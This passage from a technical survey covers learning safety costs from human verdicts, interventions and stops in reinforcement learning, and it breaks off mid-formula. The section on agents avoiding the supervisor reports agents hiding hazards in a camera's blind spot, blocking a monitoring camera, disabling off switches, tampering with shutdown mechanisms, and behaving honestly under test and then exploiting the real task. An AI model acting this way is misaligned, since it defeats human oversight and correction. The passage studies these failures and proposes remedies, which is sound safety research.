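RLSF also requires a known cost limit. With costs of 0 and 1, the limit is roughly the number of unsafe steps that the developer tolerates per episode. It is easy to set for a rule with no exceptions, where it is zero, but hard to set when the tolerance exists only in the evaluator's judgement. Chirra and colleagues tried raising the limit by a constant to offset the excess blame. This improved performance on the one task where they tested it, but their safety proof holds only if the constant is no larger than the excess, which the developer doesn't know.

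To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state to a short binary code, so that similar states usually share a code, and counts a state as new if its code hasn't appeared in a labelled episode. Requests for labels therefore decline as the agent settles into a routine. With about 1,950 requests, this method worked better than choosing 2,000 episodes at random or by the classifier's uncertainty. But it measures only the novelty of states, so a new and dangerous action in a familiar state doesn't trigger a request.

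On 7 of 11 simulated tasks, RLSF came within about 80 percent of the best run of an algorithm that knew the true cost. In the four tasks with obstacles, the evaluator labelled every step, so there was no verdict to divide. The other seven of the 11 tasks used one verdict per episode. The evaluator also labelled every step in three further driving scenarios, because the untrained agent was so unsafe that the evaluator would have had to reject every long segment. A script that knew the true cost gave all the feedback, so none of these results involve human mistakes.

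### TraCeS: each step lowers the chance of acceptance

Low and colleagues' method, TraCeS, needs neither the cost nor the limit. Like the binary search for a first violation, it assumes that violations are irreversible. This holds for a crash and for any total that can only grow, but not if the evaluator excuses a car for leaving its lane because it returned quickly.

Let $P_t$ be the predicted probability that a run is still acceptable after step $t$, with a starting value of 1. Since violations are irreversible, $P_t$ can stay level or fall but never rise. Each step multiplies it by a factor $q_t=P_t/P_{t-1}$ between 0 and 1, so for a run of $T$ steps

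$$P_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}q_t,\qquad \tilde c_t=-\log q_t,\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde c_t=-\log P_T$$

The cost of a step, $\tilde c_t$, is zero if the step leaves the prediction unchanged and large if the prediction drops sharply. The table applies this to the vehicle that swerves at step 100, using invented factors.

| Steps | Combined factor | Predicted acceptability afterwards | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
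| 1 to 99, ordinary driving | 0.98 | 0.980 | 0.02 |
| 100, swerve | 0.10 | 0.098 | 2.30 |
| 101 to 102, ordinary driving | 1.00 | 0.098 | 0.00 |
| 103 to 108, braking | 0.90 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 109 to 600, ordinary driving | 0.95 | 0.084 | 0.05 |

The costs add up to 2.48, which is $-\log 0.084$. A verdict on the whole episode tests only the product of the factors, 0.084, which would stay the same if the factors for swerving and braking were swapped. Telling the two apart requires other episodes. If braking also occurs in accepted episodes, a factor of 0.10 for braking would wrongly predict rejection there, and training would raise it.

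TraCeS keeps the likelihood that RLSF replaced. It avoids the numerical problem by adding logarithms and keeping each $\log q_t$ at or above −7. A recurrent network produces the factors and carries a summary of the run so far, so it can penalize the fifth lane departure more than the first. The policy receives the same summary because it couldn't otherwise account for a penalty that depends on the past.

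Instead of a cost limit, the developer chooses the share $d$ of episodes that should be acceptable, which Low and colleagues set to 0.9. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so the predicted acceptance rate is at least $d$ whenever

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\tilde c_t\Big]\le-\log d$$

This has the standard form of a cost constraint, so existing algorithms can enforce it. For $d=0.9$ the budget is 0.105, which is stricter than the target acceptance rate of 90 percent. If every other episode had zero cost, the budget would let the policy produce the episode in the table at most once in 24 runs, whereas the target would allow it about once in nine. But the constraint limits only the predicted acceptance rate, so the estimator has to stay accurate as the agent changes. TraCeS therefore retrains it on newly labelled episodes throughout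 training.

To choose which episodes to send to the evaluator, TraCeS has the network predict a distribution for each step's cost instead of a single number. It then divides the standard deviation of each episode's total cost by its mean and selects the episodes with the highest ratios. With 1,000 labelled episodes per run, random selection led to excessive cost on 2 of 12 tasks, while selection by this ratio did so on none. Random selection earned more reward on two of the other ten tasks.

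### Twelve tasks and a small human study

The 12 tasks involve simulated robots that have to run or circle without breaking a speed limit or crossing a boundary. A script rejected an episode once it had accumulated more than 25 unsafe steps. TraCeS averaged fewer than 25 unsafe steps on all 12 tasks, while a simpler network, which estimated a cost for each step and a limit, averaged more than 25 on seven. On PointCircle2, though, TraCeS averaged 19.8 with a standard deviation of 9.5 across eight training runs, so some of those runs probably exceeded 25.

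The comparison with RLSF, which received the true limit, covers eight tasks.

| Task | Cost: TraCeS | Cost: RLSF | Reward: TraCeS | Reward: RLSF | Labelled episodes: TraCeS | Labelled episodes: RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 16.2 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 41.9 | 5,830 | 3,244 |
| PointCircle2 | 19.8 | 2.6 | 41.1 | 39.9 | 5,465 | 3,422 |
| CarCircle1 | 11.3 | 33.8 | 17.4 | 14.3 | 4,005 | 7,479 |
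| CarCircle2 | 11.9 | 20.2 | 15.2 | 13.7 | 4,341 | 7,601 |
| Ant | 19.5 | 5.8 | 2,885 | 2,221 | 4,657 | 9,036 |
| HalfCheetah | 22.4 | 0.5 | 2,373 | 2,469 | 2,749 | 4,349 |
| Hopper | 17.1 | 20.4 | 1,611 | 1,578 | 2,993 | 6,690 |
| Walker2d | 24.1 | 0.3 | 2,211 | 2,798 | 5,735 | 15,227 |

RLSF earned more reward than TraCeS on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and its policies were much safer. TraCeS earned more reward on the two PointCircle tasks, but it used 60 to 80 percent more labelled episodes than RLSF. When Low and colleagues limited TraCeS to 3,000 labelled episodes on those tasks, it stayed within the safety limit but no longer earned more reward than RLSF.

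The comparison may put RLSF at a disadvantage. RLSF assumes that one unsafe step is enough for rejection, but here a run fails only after many unsafe steps. Once a run has failed, every longer prefix counts as rejected, along with any harmless steps that follow. This may be why RLSF's policies often stayed so far below the limit.

The number of labelled episodes also understates the labelling involved. For the tasks in the table, the script gave a verdict every 20 steps, so a 1,000-step Walker2d episode had 50 verdicts, and TraCeS received about 287,000 verdicts for that task. A person using prefix search could find which two checkpoints the violation fell between with about six answers per episode. The episode counts also exclude the labelled data that both methods trained on beforehand.

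TraCeS had more trouble when it received only a single verdict at the end of each episode. Low and colleagues tested this setting on four tasks with 5,000 labelled episodes each. The average cost stayed below 25 on Ant and CarRun but was 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah. Wrong labels also caused trouble on some tasks. With 1,000 labelled episodes, TraCeS exceeded the limit on Hopper when 5, 10 or 20 percent of labels were wrong. Low and colleagues call the method robust to moderate noise, which fits the other three tasks they tested better than Hopper.

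In the human study, an annotator watched HalfCheetah episodes and rejected any in which the body fell over within 150 steps. Each method had three independent training runs, with 100 labelled episodes per run. The annotator then judged ten new episodes from each run without knowing which method had produced them. TraCeS's agent stayed upright in 20 of 30 episodes, RLSF's in 15 and the simpler network's in 10.

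A difference of five episodes in 30 between TraCeS and RLSF could easily be chance. A fall is much easier to recognise than a risky overtaking manoeuvre. Low and colleagues also turned off the task reward, so the agent never had to choose between safety and progress. The study shows that an agent can learn something from 100 human verdicts, but a third of the episodes still ended in a fall.

### Useful costs need not be true costs

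Low and colleagues emphasise that their learned costs are surrogates for controlling the agent and needn't match the true ones. Verdicts can't determine the true costs even in principle, because every verdict stays the same if all the costs and the limit are doubled, or if cost is moved between two steps that always occur together. The learned costs tend to peak near where the true total crosses the limit, but they can lead to an acceptable policy without explaining why the evaluator rejected the old one.

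This matters when a developer reuses the cost. An agent that has learned to avoid both swerving and braking may pass its episodes, but the same cost function could be harmful in a vehicle that has to brake for pedestrians. Reuse can work when the learner sees only relevant features. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost on a simple simulated robot, leaving out measurements of the robot's own motion, and used it to train a four-legged robot. On a circling task, the four-legged robot earned a reward of 2.00, compared with 2.69 with the true cost, and violated the rule less often.

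TraCeS resembles an older idea called return decomposition. In RUDDER, a method from 2019, a sequence model predicts an episode's final return from the part seen so far. The credit for step $t$, as the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) explains, is the change in that prediction:

$$c_t=\hat R(s_{0:t})-\hat R(s_{0:t-1})$$

TraCeS does the same with the logarithm of the predicted acceptability, but allows only decreases. Several successors apply RUDDER's idea to language models. SPA-RL trains a small network to estimate progress and credits each step with the increase in that estimate. RED estimates how much each token (a word or part of a word) adds to a reward model's score.

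Predictions of the final result change at the earliest warning sign. If braking always follows a swerve, a good predictor already predicts rejection after the swerve, so braking gets little additional blame. That is correct here, but the same method can blame the wrong step. If the vehicle always slowed slightly before swerving, the prediction would drop at the slowing, and most of the blame would go to the slowing instead of the swerve.

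### One reward for a whole conversation

Language-model agents have the same problem on a larger scale. An agent may exchange dozens of messages with a user and call many software tools before a program checks the final result. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), attempts each task $G$ times and gives every token in attempt $i$ the same advantage:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}R_j$$

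Suppose an agent cancels the wrong booking, notices, restores it and cancels the right one. The final database is correct, so $R_i=1$. If half the attempts succeed, every token in this one gets an advantage of +0.5, and training reinforces the wrong cancellation along with the repair.

Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, use the user's next message to distinguish them. Their method, Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA), treats everything the agent does between two user messages as one segment. A user who confirms, finishes or supplies requested information gives the segment a score of +1. A user who asks for clarification, challenges a solution or changes the goal gives it −1, and vague replies score 0. FACA compares the score with those at the same point in other attempts at the task, which yields a local advantage $A^{\text{p}}$,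 and adds it to the advantage from the final result:

$$A=A^{\text{o}}+0.5\,A^{\text{p}}$$

On nine customer-service benchmarks, FACA raised the average success rate from 34.7 to 40.6 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 42.5 to 52.7 percent for a 14-billion-parameter one. Most of the gain came from two telecom benchmarks. Without them, the larger model improved by only about 0.4 points on average. It got worse on two of the three retail benchmarks. In the telecom tasks, users carry out instructions on their own devices and report what happened, so their replies contain evidence about the agent's last actions. A retail customer often can't see whether the agent changed the right record.

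The timing and content of the reactions both mattered. In a single run with the smaller model, FACA averaged 39.4 percent. When Zhao and colleagues moved each reaction by one segment, the average fell to 33.9 percent, and with random reactions it fell to 32.7, both below the 34.7 percent without reactions. All the users were simulated, and the simulator supplied a hidden label for each reaction, which real users don't do. *EIBench* (2026) likewise bases its turn-by-turn rewards on changes in a simulated user's emotions and relationship with the agent.

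User reactions are a weak guide to safety when the user can't see the harm. If a customer thanked an agent for a refund that the agent had no authority to give, FACA would reward the segment. It would also penalise a good segment if the user happened to change plans.

### When even credit is better

Focusing credit on a few turns can be worse than spreading it evenly. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, trained a shopping-support agent whose only feedback came from the final state of a database. In 98 percent of attempts, all the measurable progress occurred in one turn, when the agent wrote its changes. But success took five to eight tool calls, including lookups of the customer and the order that changed nothing in the database.

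They compared ways of dividing the same advantage among an episode's turns. Dividing it evenly gave an average score of 0.563 on a measure of partial success. Concentrating it on the turns with visible progress gave 0.510, below the untrained agent's 0.522. Concentrating it on random turns gave 0.513, so the information about progress had no measurable benefit. The experiment used a single training update and at most five seeds per method, but concentrated credit also did worse with another model family and on another benchmark.

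FACA is consistent with this result because it adds local credit to an even share and uses new information from the user. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) also uses additional evidence. Its method checks whether an agent's searches found the needed material and whether its answer was correct. Useful searches keep some positive credit even if the agent then gives a wrong answer. Developers trying any such scheme should compare it with even credit and with the same amounts of credit assigned to random turns, as Zhou and colleagues recommend.

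Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, up to July 2026. It groups them into five families by how they compute credit.

| Family | How it estimates credit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Continues several times from the same point and averages the results | Cost, and restoring that point exactly |
| Temporal difference | Trains a network to predict future reward and uses changes in the prediction | Errors in the network's predictions |
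| Language-model critic | Has a language model read the run and grade each step | Bias, especially when a model grades itself |
| Game theory | Averages what each part adds across combinations of the other parts | $2^n$ combinations for $n$ parts |
| Information theory | Measures how much a turn raises the estimated chance of success | Needs a reliable estimate of that chance |

Zhang also proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not be enough to tell even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a server is in one of two equally likely conditions that the log doesn't record. The agent uses command A in the first and command B in the second, and always succeeds. Perhaps A works in both conditions and B only in the second, which would make A the better command. But the log would be identical if B worked in both and A only in the first, which would make B better.

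Restoring the same state and trying both actions resolves the ambiguity. In a simulator, a developer could return the vehicle to step 103 and run it with and without braking, which would separate the effect of braking from that of the swerve even if the two had always occurred together. Restoring the state of a language-model agent takes more than feeding the same text back into the model, because the database, web page or user may have changed.

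### Asking for a sentence instead of a verdict

A supervisor who knows what went wrong can write it down. A comment such as "The swerve was the mistake, and the braking was right" identifies the wrong action without requiring episodes in which the two actions occur separately. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi (2026) tested this approach with 26 people. An agent had to learn a hidden ten-step path across a grid with landmarks such as a chair and a clock. People wrote comments on its attempts, and a language model used each comment to label particular squares good or bad.

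After four comments, 25.5 percent of the learned policies followed the path exactly. Correct labels for every visited square gave 25.0 percent. Three other methods gave 0 percent: applying an accurate score for the whole attempt equally to all its squares, choosing the better of two attempts, and spreading a comment's overall tone across the attempt. Comments can also mention places the agent hasn't visited, which helps explain why they did better than the correct labels after the first round.

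These results depended on telling people how to write their feedback. Without guidance, they referred to the hidden path or to earlier attempts, which the language model didn't have access to, and none of the learned policies was perfect. Short instructions to name steps or landmarks and to judge each attempt separately raised the success rate to 25.5 percent, but only 70.6 percent of the labels were correct. A safety application would need to check those labels before training on them, for example by showing the supervisor which steps the model has marked.

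The comments can also come from a model. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model reads a finished run and writes short feedback on each turn. A copy of the model is given this feedback and scores the agent's tokens. When the copy was given a complete successful demonstration instead, training made the agent worse than before, because the copy rewarded actions from the demonstration that didn't suit the agent's situation. Human supervisors who write comments should likewise describe what went wrong at a particular step, since an action that worked in another run may be wrong in this one.

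## When the agent learns to avoid the supervisor

A developer can penalise every stop, without working out which step caused it, and let reinforcement learning find behaviour that leads to fewer stops. This doesn't require a delay density, an intervention window or a model of the cost. But the agent then learns to prevent stops, which it can do without making hazards rarer.

### Fewer stops, same danger

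Suppose a hazard occurs in 10 percent of episodes, and the supervisor notices 80 percent of hazards and stops the agent each time. The supervisor then stops the agent in 8 percent of episodes. The table shows three ways training could halve that rate.

| | Episodes with a hazard | Share of hazards noticed | Episodes with a stop | Episodes with an unnoticed hazard | Episodes in which the agent tries the task |
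|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 80% | 8% | 2% | 100% |
| Real safety | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% | 100% |
| Refusing half the tasks | 5% | 80% | 4% | 1% | 50% |
| Hazards moved out of sight | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% | 100% |

All three changes reduce the penalty by the same amount, although the last one triples the number of unnoticed hazards. The stop rate is the hazard rate multiplied by the chance that the supervisor notices, so cutting either factor by a given percentage has the same effect, and training tends to change whichever is easier to change. Adding a reward for finishing the task discourages the agent from refusing it but not from concealing hazards. If driving more safely means driving more slowly, and driving where the supervisor's camera has a poor view takes no extra time, the agent earns more reward by driving where the view is poor.

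The agent can learn this without intending to, or even being able to represent a supervisor. If episodes near the right-hand kerb have fewer stops because the camera shows that side badly, training makes the actions in those episodes more likely.

When *HAIM-DRL* (2024) gave a car in a driving simulator a constant penalty of 1 for every human takeover, the car learned to refuse to move from its starting point. The paper suggests that badly timed takeovers were to blame. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), an agent moves boxes under a camera on a deliberately simple 4-by-4 grid. It can conceal its actions by blocking the camera, which switches off a monitoring penalty and lets it score twice. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent blocked the camera at a rate of 91.5 percent. The grid was built to make this possible, so the figure shows that a learner can find the strategy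 but doesn't indicate how often this would happen elsewhere. Some language-model agents have also tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, according to work cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

Dropping the penalty for takeovers can cause the opposite problem, where the agent learns to provoke them. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a simulated car with a human who could take over. Their learner estimated the value of the car and human's combined actions, so an action that led to a rescue could look good. Without a penalty, the car could learn to drive off the edge of the road to force the human to take control.

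### How RLIF passes a penalty backward

*RLIF* (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback; Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step. Reinforcement learning evaluates an action by what follows it as well as by its immediate reward, so this method differs from the similar-looking rule that blamed the braking in the vehicle example.

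Suppose that after the agent swerves at step 100, the supervisor stops the vehicle at step 108 whatever the agent does in between. The penalty is assigned to step 107. With a discount factor of 0.99, swerving at step 100 has a value of $-0.99^7\approx-0.93$, while driving straight has a value of 0 because no stop follows. At step 103, braking and not braking lead to the same stop, so braking looks no worse. Once the agent has tried enough alternatives, it attributes the penalty to the swerve.

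The result is different if the agent's response changes the chance of a stop. Suppose hard braking catches the supervisor's attention and leads to a stop 90 percent of the time, while rolling quietly along the verge leads to one 60 percent of the time. Without discounting, braking is worth −0.9 and rolling on is worth −0.6, so the agent learns not to brake. Both values accurately predict how often stops occur, so collecting more data would not correct the behavior.

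Luo and colleagues assume that people are more likely to intervene when the agent's action is poor. Their simulated supervisor usually stepped in when the agent's action had a clearly lower long-run value than the expert's, according to a reference estimate. On a task where a robot hand rotates a pen, RLIF averaged 78 with these interventions and 35 with random ones, while HG-DAgger averaged 54. On a simulated two-legged walker, the corresponding scores were 104, 67 and 37. The timing of the interventions therefore carried useful information.

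RLIF also worked with a human supervisor. A real robot arm learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in every test after six rounds of interaction, which took about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth in 95 percent of tests after seven rounds. Robot-arm tasks may suit the method because, as *Q-OIL* found, people tend to step in when an arm stalls, so the arm is penalised for idling too. A safety driver who reacts only to danger does not penalise the agent for idling.

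### Many policies avoid every stop

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, explain why a stop penalty alone often fails to produce the intended behaviour. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of time, with later steps discounted, that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the supervisor stops that action with probability $\phi(s,a)$, the policy's stop rate is

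$$\mathcal I(d^\pi)=\sum_{s,a}d^\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$$

The possible values of $d^\pi$ form a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The stop rate is linear in $d^\pi$, so the values with the lowest stop rate make up one face. That face can be a single corner or a large flat side.

Only the expert's policy avoids every stop if the supervisor stops all actions that differ from the expert's, but almost any policy does if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state. A vehicle that drives safely to its destination, one that circles the block and one that stays parked may all have a stop rate of zero.

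Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by the largest difference in true reward between two policies on this face. If the difference is small, any policy with the fewest stops will do, but if it is large, the developer needs another source of information about the task. They also prove that no rule for choosing among these policies suits every task, because for any policy the rule picks, some reward function makes another policy on the face better.

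The analysis handles earlier mistakes correctly when a stop-free policy exists. It can rule out an action that the supervisor never stops if that action leads to a state where a stop is unavoidable. The swerve in the vehicle example is such an action.

RLIF uses a form of reinforcement learning that adds a small bonus for varied actions. Pronovost and colleagues show that, as this bonus shrinks, RLIF picks the most varied behaviour among the policies that avoid stops, whether or not it finishes the task. They demonstrated this in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad. The simulated supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF's agent learned to avoid stops by staying away from the ground instead of landing. Different training runs also produced quite different flights, as one would expect when many behaviours avoid the penalty.

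### RIFT and the value of a prior policy

Pronovost and colleagues' own method, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a prior policy $\pi_0$, which a developer might train by imitating demonstrations. It looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(-\phi(s_t,a_t)-\omega\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(s_t)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

The first term penalises stops. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the prior's, and $\omega$ is a small weight. Among policies that avoid stops, those that behave like the prior therefore score better. In Lunar Lander, if the prior tends to head for the landing pad, a slow landing scores better than hovering. RIFT learned to land under the same supervisor that had led RLIF to avoid the ground.

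To test the effect of delay, Pronovost and colleagues made the simulated supervisor press stop a fixed number of steps after the agent's action met the criterion. The table gives the share of successful landings, with 95 percent confidence intervals for RLIF.

| Delay in steps | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 ± 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.46 ± 0.21 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.27 ± 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.44 ± 0.19 | 0.99 |
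| 16 | 0.39 ± 0.20 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.35 ± 0.27 | 0.99 |
| 32 | 0.01 ± 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 0.99 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the delays from 4 to 20 steps, but the collapse at 32 and 64 is clear. If an episode ended during the delay, the stop came on its last step, so with a long delay the penalty may sometimes have fallen on the landing itself.

RIFT's steady score doesn't show that it blamed the right step, because the experiment measured landings, and a policy that starts with some ability to land is hurt less by a misplaced penalty. Pronovost and colleagues confirmed the prior's importance by training one on the stop penalty alone. That prior landed in almost half of its attempts, but RIFT barely improved on it because the prior contained no information beyond the stops. With a prior that picks actions uniformly at random, RIFT has the same objective as RLIF.

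RIFT can also leave hazards that the supervisor misses. When the simulated supervisor watched only the craft's horizontal motion, RIFT's remaining failures were crashes into the ground, which this supervisor never penalised. A prior that drives too close to the verge in the camera's blind spot would probably keep doing so.

All the supervisors were simulated, either by a well-trained policy or by fixed rules about speed and position. This matters most for missed stops, because the simulated misses were random and the agent couldn't learn to cause them. RIFT still landed 95 percent of the time when the supervisor missed 99 percent of the steps that called for a stop, but even at that rate, a violation lasting 100 steps would still have led to a stop 63 percent of the time. A real blind spot produces no stops for as long as the agent stays in it. False stops did more damage than missed ones,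 because they cut episodes short and hid what would have happened next. RIFT's success rate fell to 61 percent when the chance of a false stop during a normal-length episode reached 99 percent.

Another reason for caution is that the gap between RLIF and RIFT could be different with human supervisors. *Q-OIL* ranked six learning algorithms by their success with simulated supervisors and compared the rankings with results from real people. A simulated supervisor that responded to stalled progress reproduced the human ranking exactly. One that responded to poor individual actions, as the main simulated supervisors for RLIF and RIFT do, matched it less closely. This evidence is limited because the comparison covered only six algorithms and the progress model was tuned on human data.

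### When a stop ends all future reward

An agent can learn to avoid stops even if they carry no penalty. Let $V(s)$ again be the expected return from state $s$, let $e$ be 1 if the supervisor stops the agent and 0 otherwise, and let $s'$ be the state the agent has just reached. When a stop occurs, a learner can use either of two targets for the value of the last action:

$$\text{termination: } -e\qquad\qquad\text{truncation: } -e+\gamma V(s')$$

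The learner counts future reward as zero when an episode terminates, because nothing more could have happened. When an episode is truncated, recording ended but the task could have continued, so the learner adds an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

Suppose a vehicle earns 1 for every step of normal driving and the discount factor is 0.99, so $V(s')$ is about 100. If we ignore the driving reward for the current step, a stop has a target of −1 under termination and 98 under truncation. Without the penalty of 1, the targets are 0 and 99. Marking the stop as terminal therefore has the same effect as adding a penalty of 99.

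Pronovost and colleagues tested this in Lunar Lander by setting the stop penalty to zero and marking stops as terminal. The agent learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, even though with no penalty it should have stayed close to its prior policy. The researchers therefore treat every stop as a truncation.

Whether making stops terminal encourages the agent to avoid them or provoke them depends on the sign of future reward. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two small test problems in which the agent can end an episode early, one with a reward of +1 per step and one with −1. An algorithm that wrongly gives final states a value of zero can be biased toward ending episodes or toward prolonging them. If every step of driving gives a reward of −1, $V(s')$ is about −100, so a terminal stop spares the agent a large loss, and the agent may learn to provoke stops. RLIF's own rewards are never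 positive, so making stops terminal encourages avoidance there only if something else, such as the bonus for varied actions, makes future value positive.

*Gymnasium* (2024), a standard software interface for reinforcement learning, has separate signals for termination, which depends on the state the agent has reached, and truncation, which usually comes from a time limit. The distinction affects what an agent learns. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an agent in a small grid world learned the best long-term route only when it kept counting future reward beyond the time limit. An agent should usually keep counting future reward beyond a supervisor's stop too, while a crash that ends the task should count as termination.

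The drawback of truncation is that the learner has to estimate $V(s')$ for states in which every recorded episode ends. If it overestimates that value, the agent may head toward the stop. The learner would have some evidence for its estimate if a person or a safe controller continued for a few seconds after each stop and the results were recorded.

Some methods deliberately reduce the weight of future rewards after a violation. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simulation running but multiplies that weight by $\exp(-\lambda\sum_i c_i)$, where the $c_i$ are the sizes of the violations and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reduction. This gives the agent a reason to avoid violations when the simulator measures them directly. If a human stop triggered the same reduction, the agent would also gain by making violations harder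 to notice.

### Algorithms that ignore an override

An agent trained on a separate task reward can also learn to avoid interruptions because they reduce that reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying them in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, and the robot earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent going out, an outdoor job earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot learns to stay inside even when it is dry.

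They treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy. With $I(s)$ describing when an interruption should occur, $\theta$ the probability that it takes effect, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ the policy imposed on the agent, the resulting behaviour is

$$\theta I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a\mid s)+\big(1-\theta I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, its own policy $\pi$ approaches the best behaviour for a world in which no more interruptions will occur. Whether this happens depends on a small difference in how the agent learns. For the value of an action that earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, two common algorithms use these targets:

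$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma Q(s',a_{t+1})$$

Q-learning updates its estimates using the value of the best available next action, whatever the supervisor actually makes the agent do. Sarsa uses the action that was carried out, $a_{t+1}$, so interruptions affect its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. In their counterexample, the best uninterrupted policy has a value of 2, but frequent interruptions reduce it to less than 1.75. A policy that never reaches the place where interruptions happen has a value of 1.8, so Sarsa learns that policy instead. Their Safe Sarsa avoids the problem by drawing the next action in the target from the agent's own policy.

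The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. If the operator's button always worked, the agent might never see what happens beyond the point of interruption. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let $\theta$, the probability that an interruption takes effect, start below 1 and rise toward it, so some stops fail during training. They also left open whether methods that search directly for a good policy could be made safely interruptible. Failed stops may be acceptable in a simulator but are hardly acceptable near a real road.

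*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the theory to any system that changes an agent's actions. Its model adds a function $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The supervisor can therefore respond to the whole policy as well as the current action.

They tested four algorithms on a problem in which the agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, but gets the one it didn't choose 10 percent of the time. Doing the task as intended earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in each. Before the real task, a supervisor runs the policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. The average rewards in the table follow from these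 numbers.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa (like Safe Sarsa) | Real task | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa (uses the executed action) | Simulated task | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
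| Evolution strategies (keep policy variants that earn more) | Real task | Works honestly | Exploits unnoticed | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose the real task would average 1.8. Empirical Sarsa moves to the unsupervised task, and evolution strategies find a policy that passes the test and then exploits the real task. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earn the least, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably the best choices because their behaviour makes the faulty reward obvious to the supervisor. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 training runs.

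Ignoring overrides can also be a disadvantage. In one grid world, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. A developer can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by choosing which action to record. With Q-learning, recording the executed action makes the agent ignore an override, while recording the proposed action makes the agent adapt to the override as part of the environment. This is another reason to log both the proposed and executed actions.

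These results don't make RLIF safe, even if it uses an algorithm related to Q-learning. The guarantees cover overrides that leave the reward unchanged. If each stop carries a reward of −1, avoiding stops becomes part of the task. Marking stops as terminal has a similar effect when future reward is positive. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is already correct. An agent that ignores stops learns nothing from them about a hazard missing from its reward.

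### Measuring the hazard separately from the stop

The most direct remedy is to use the stop only to end the danger and to set the penalty separately. After the run, a reviewer could watch the recording, mark where each hazard began and judge how serious it was, including hazards for which the supervisor didn't stop the agent. The agent would then receive no penalty for a false alarm. This review takes time, and it helps only if the reviewer can see what the supervisor missed. A reviewer who watches footage from the same badly placed camera will miss the same hazards, so the recording should come from a sensor that the agent can't block.

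A developer can distinguish real safety from concealment by reviewing a random sample of episodes without stops. In the example at the start of this section, after real improvement, 1 percent of all episodes contain an unnoticed hazard and 96 percent have no stop, so a sample of 200 unstopped episodes would contain about two hazards. If training has instead moved hazards to where the supervisor does not see them, the same sample would contain about 12. The developer should also count how often the agent attempts and finishes the task, because an agent that refuses tasks would also produce few hazards. If hazards are very rare, a sample of this size will probably contain none.

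With takeovers, the learner can adjust the penalty to how much the human disagreed with the agent. Li and colleagues replaced the constant cost of a takeover with

$$C(s,a)=1-\frac{a^{\top}a_h}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}$$

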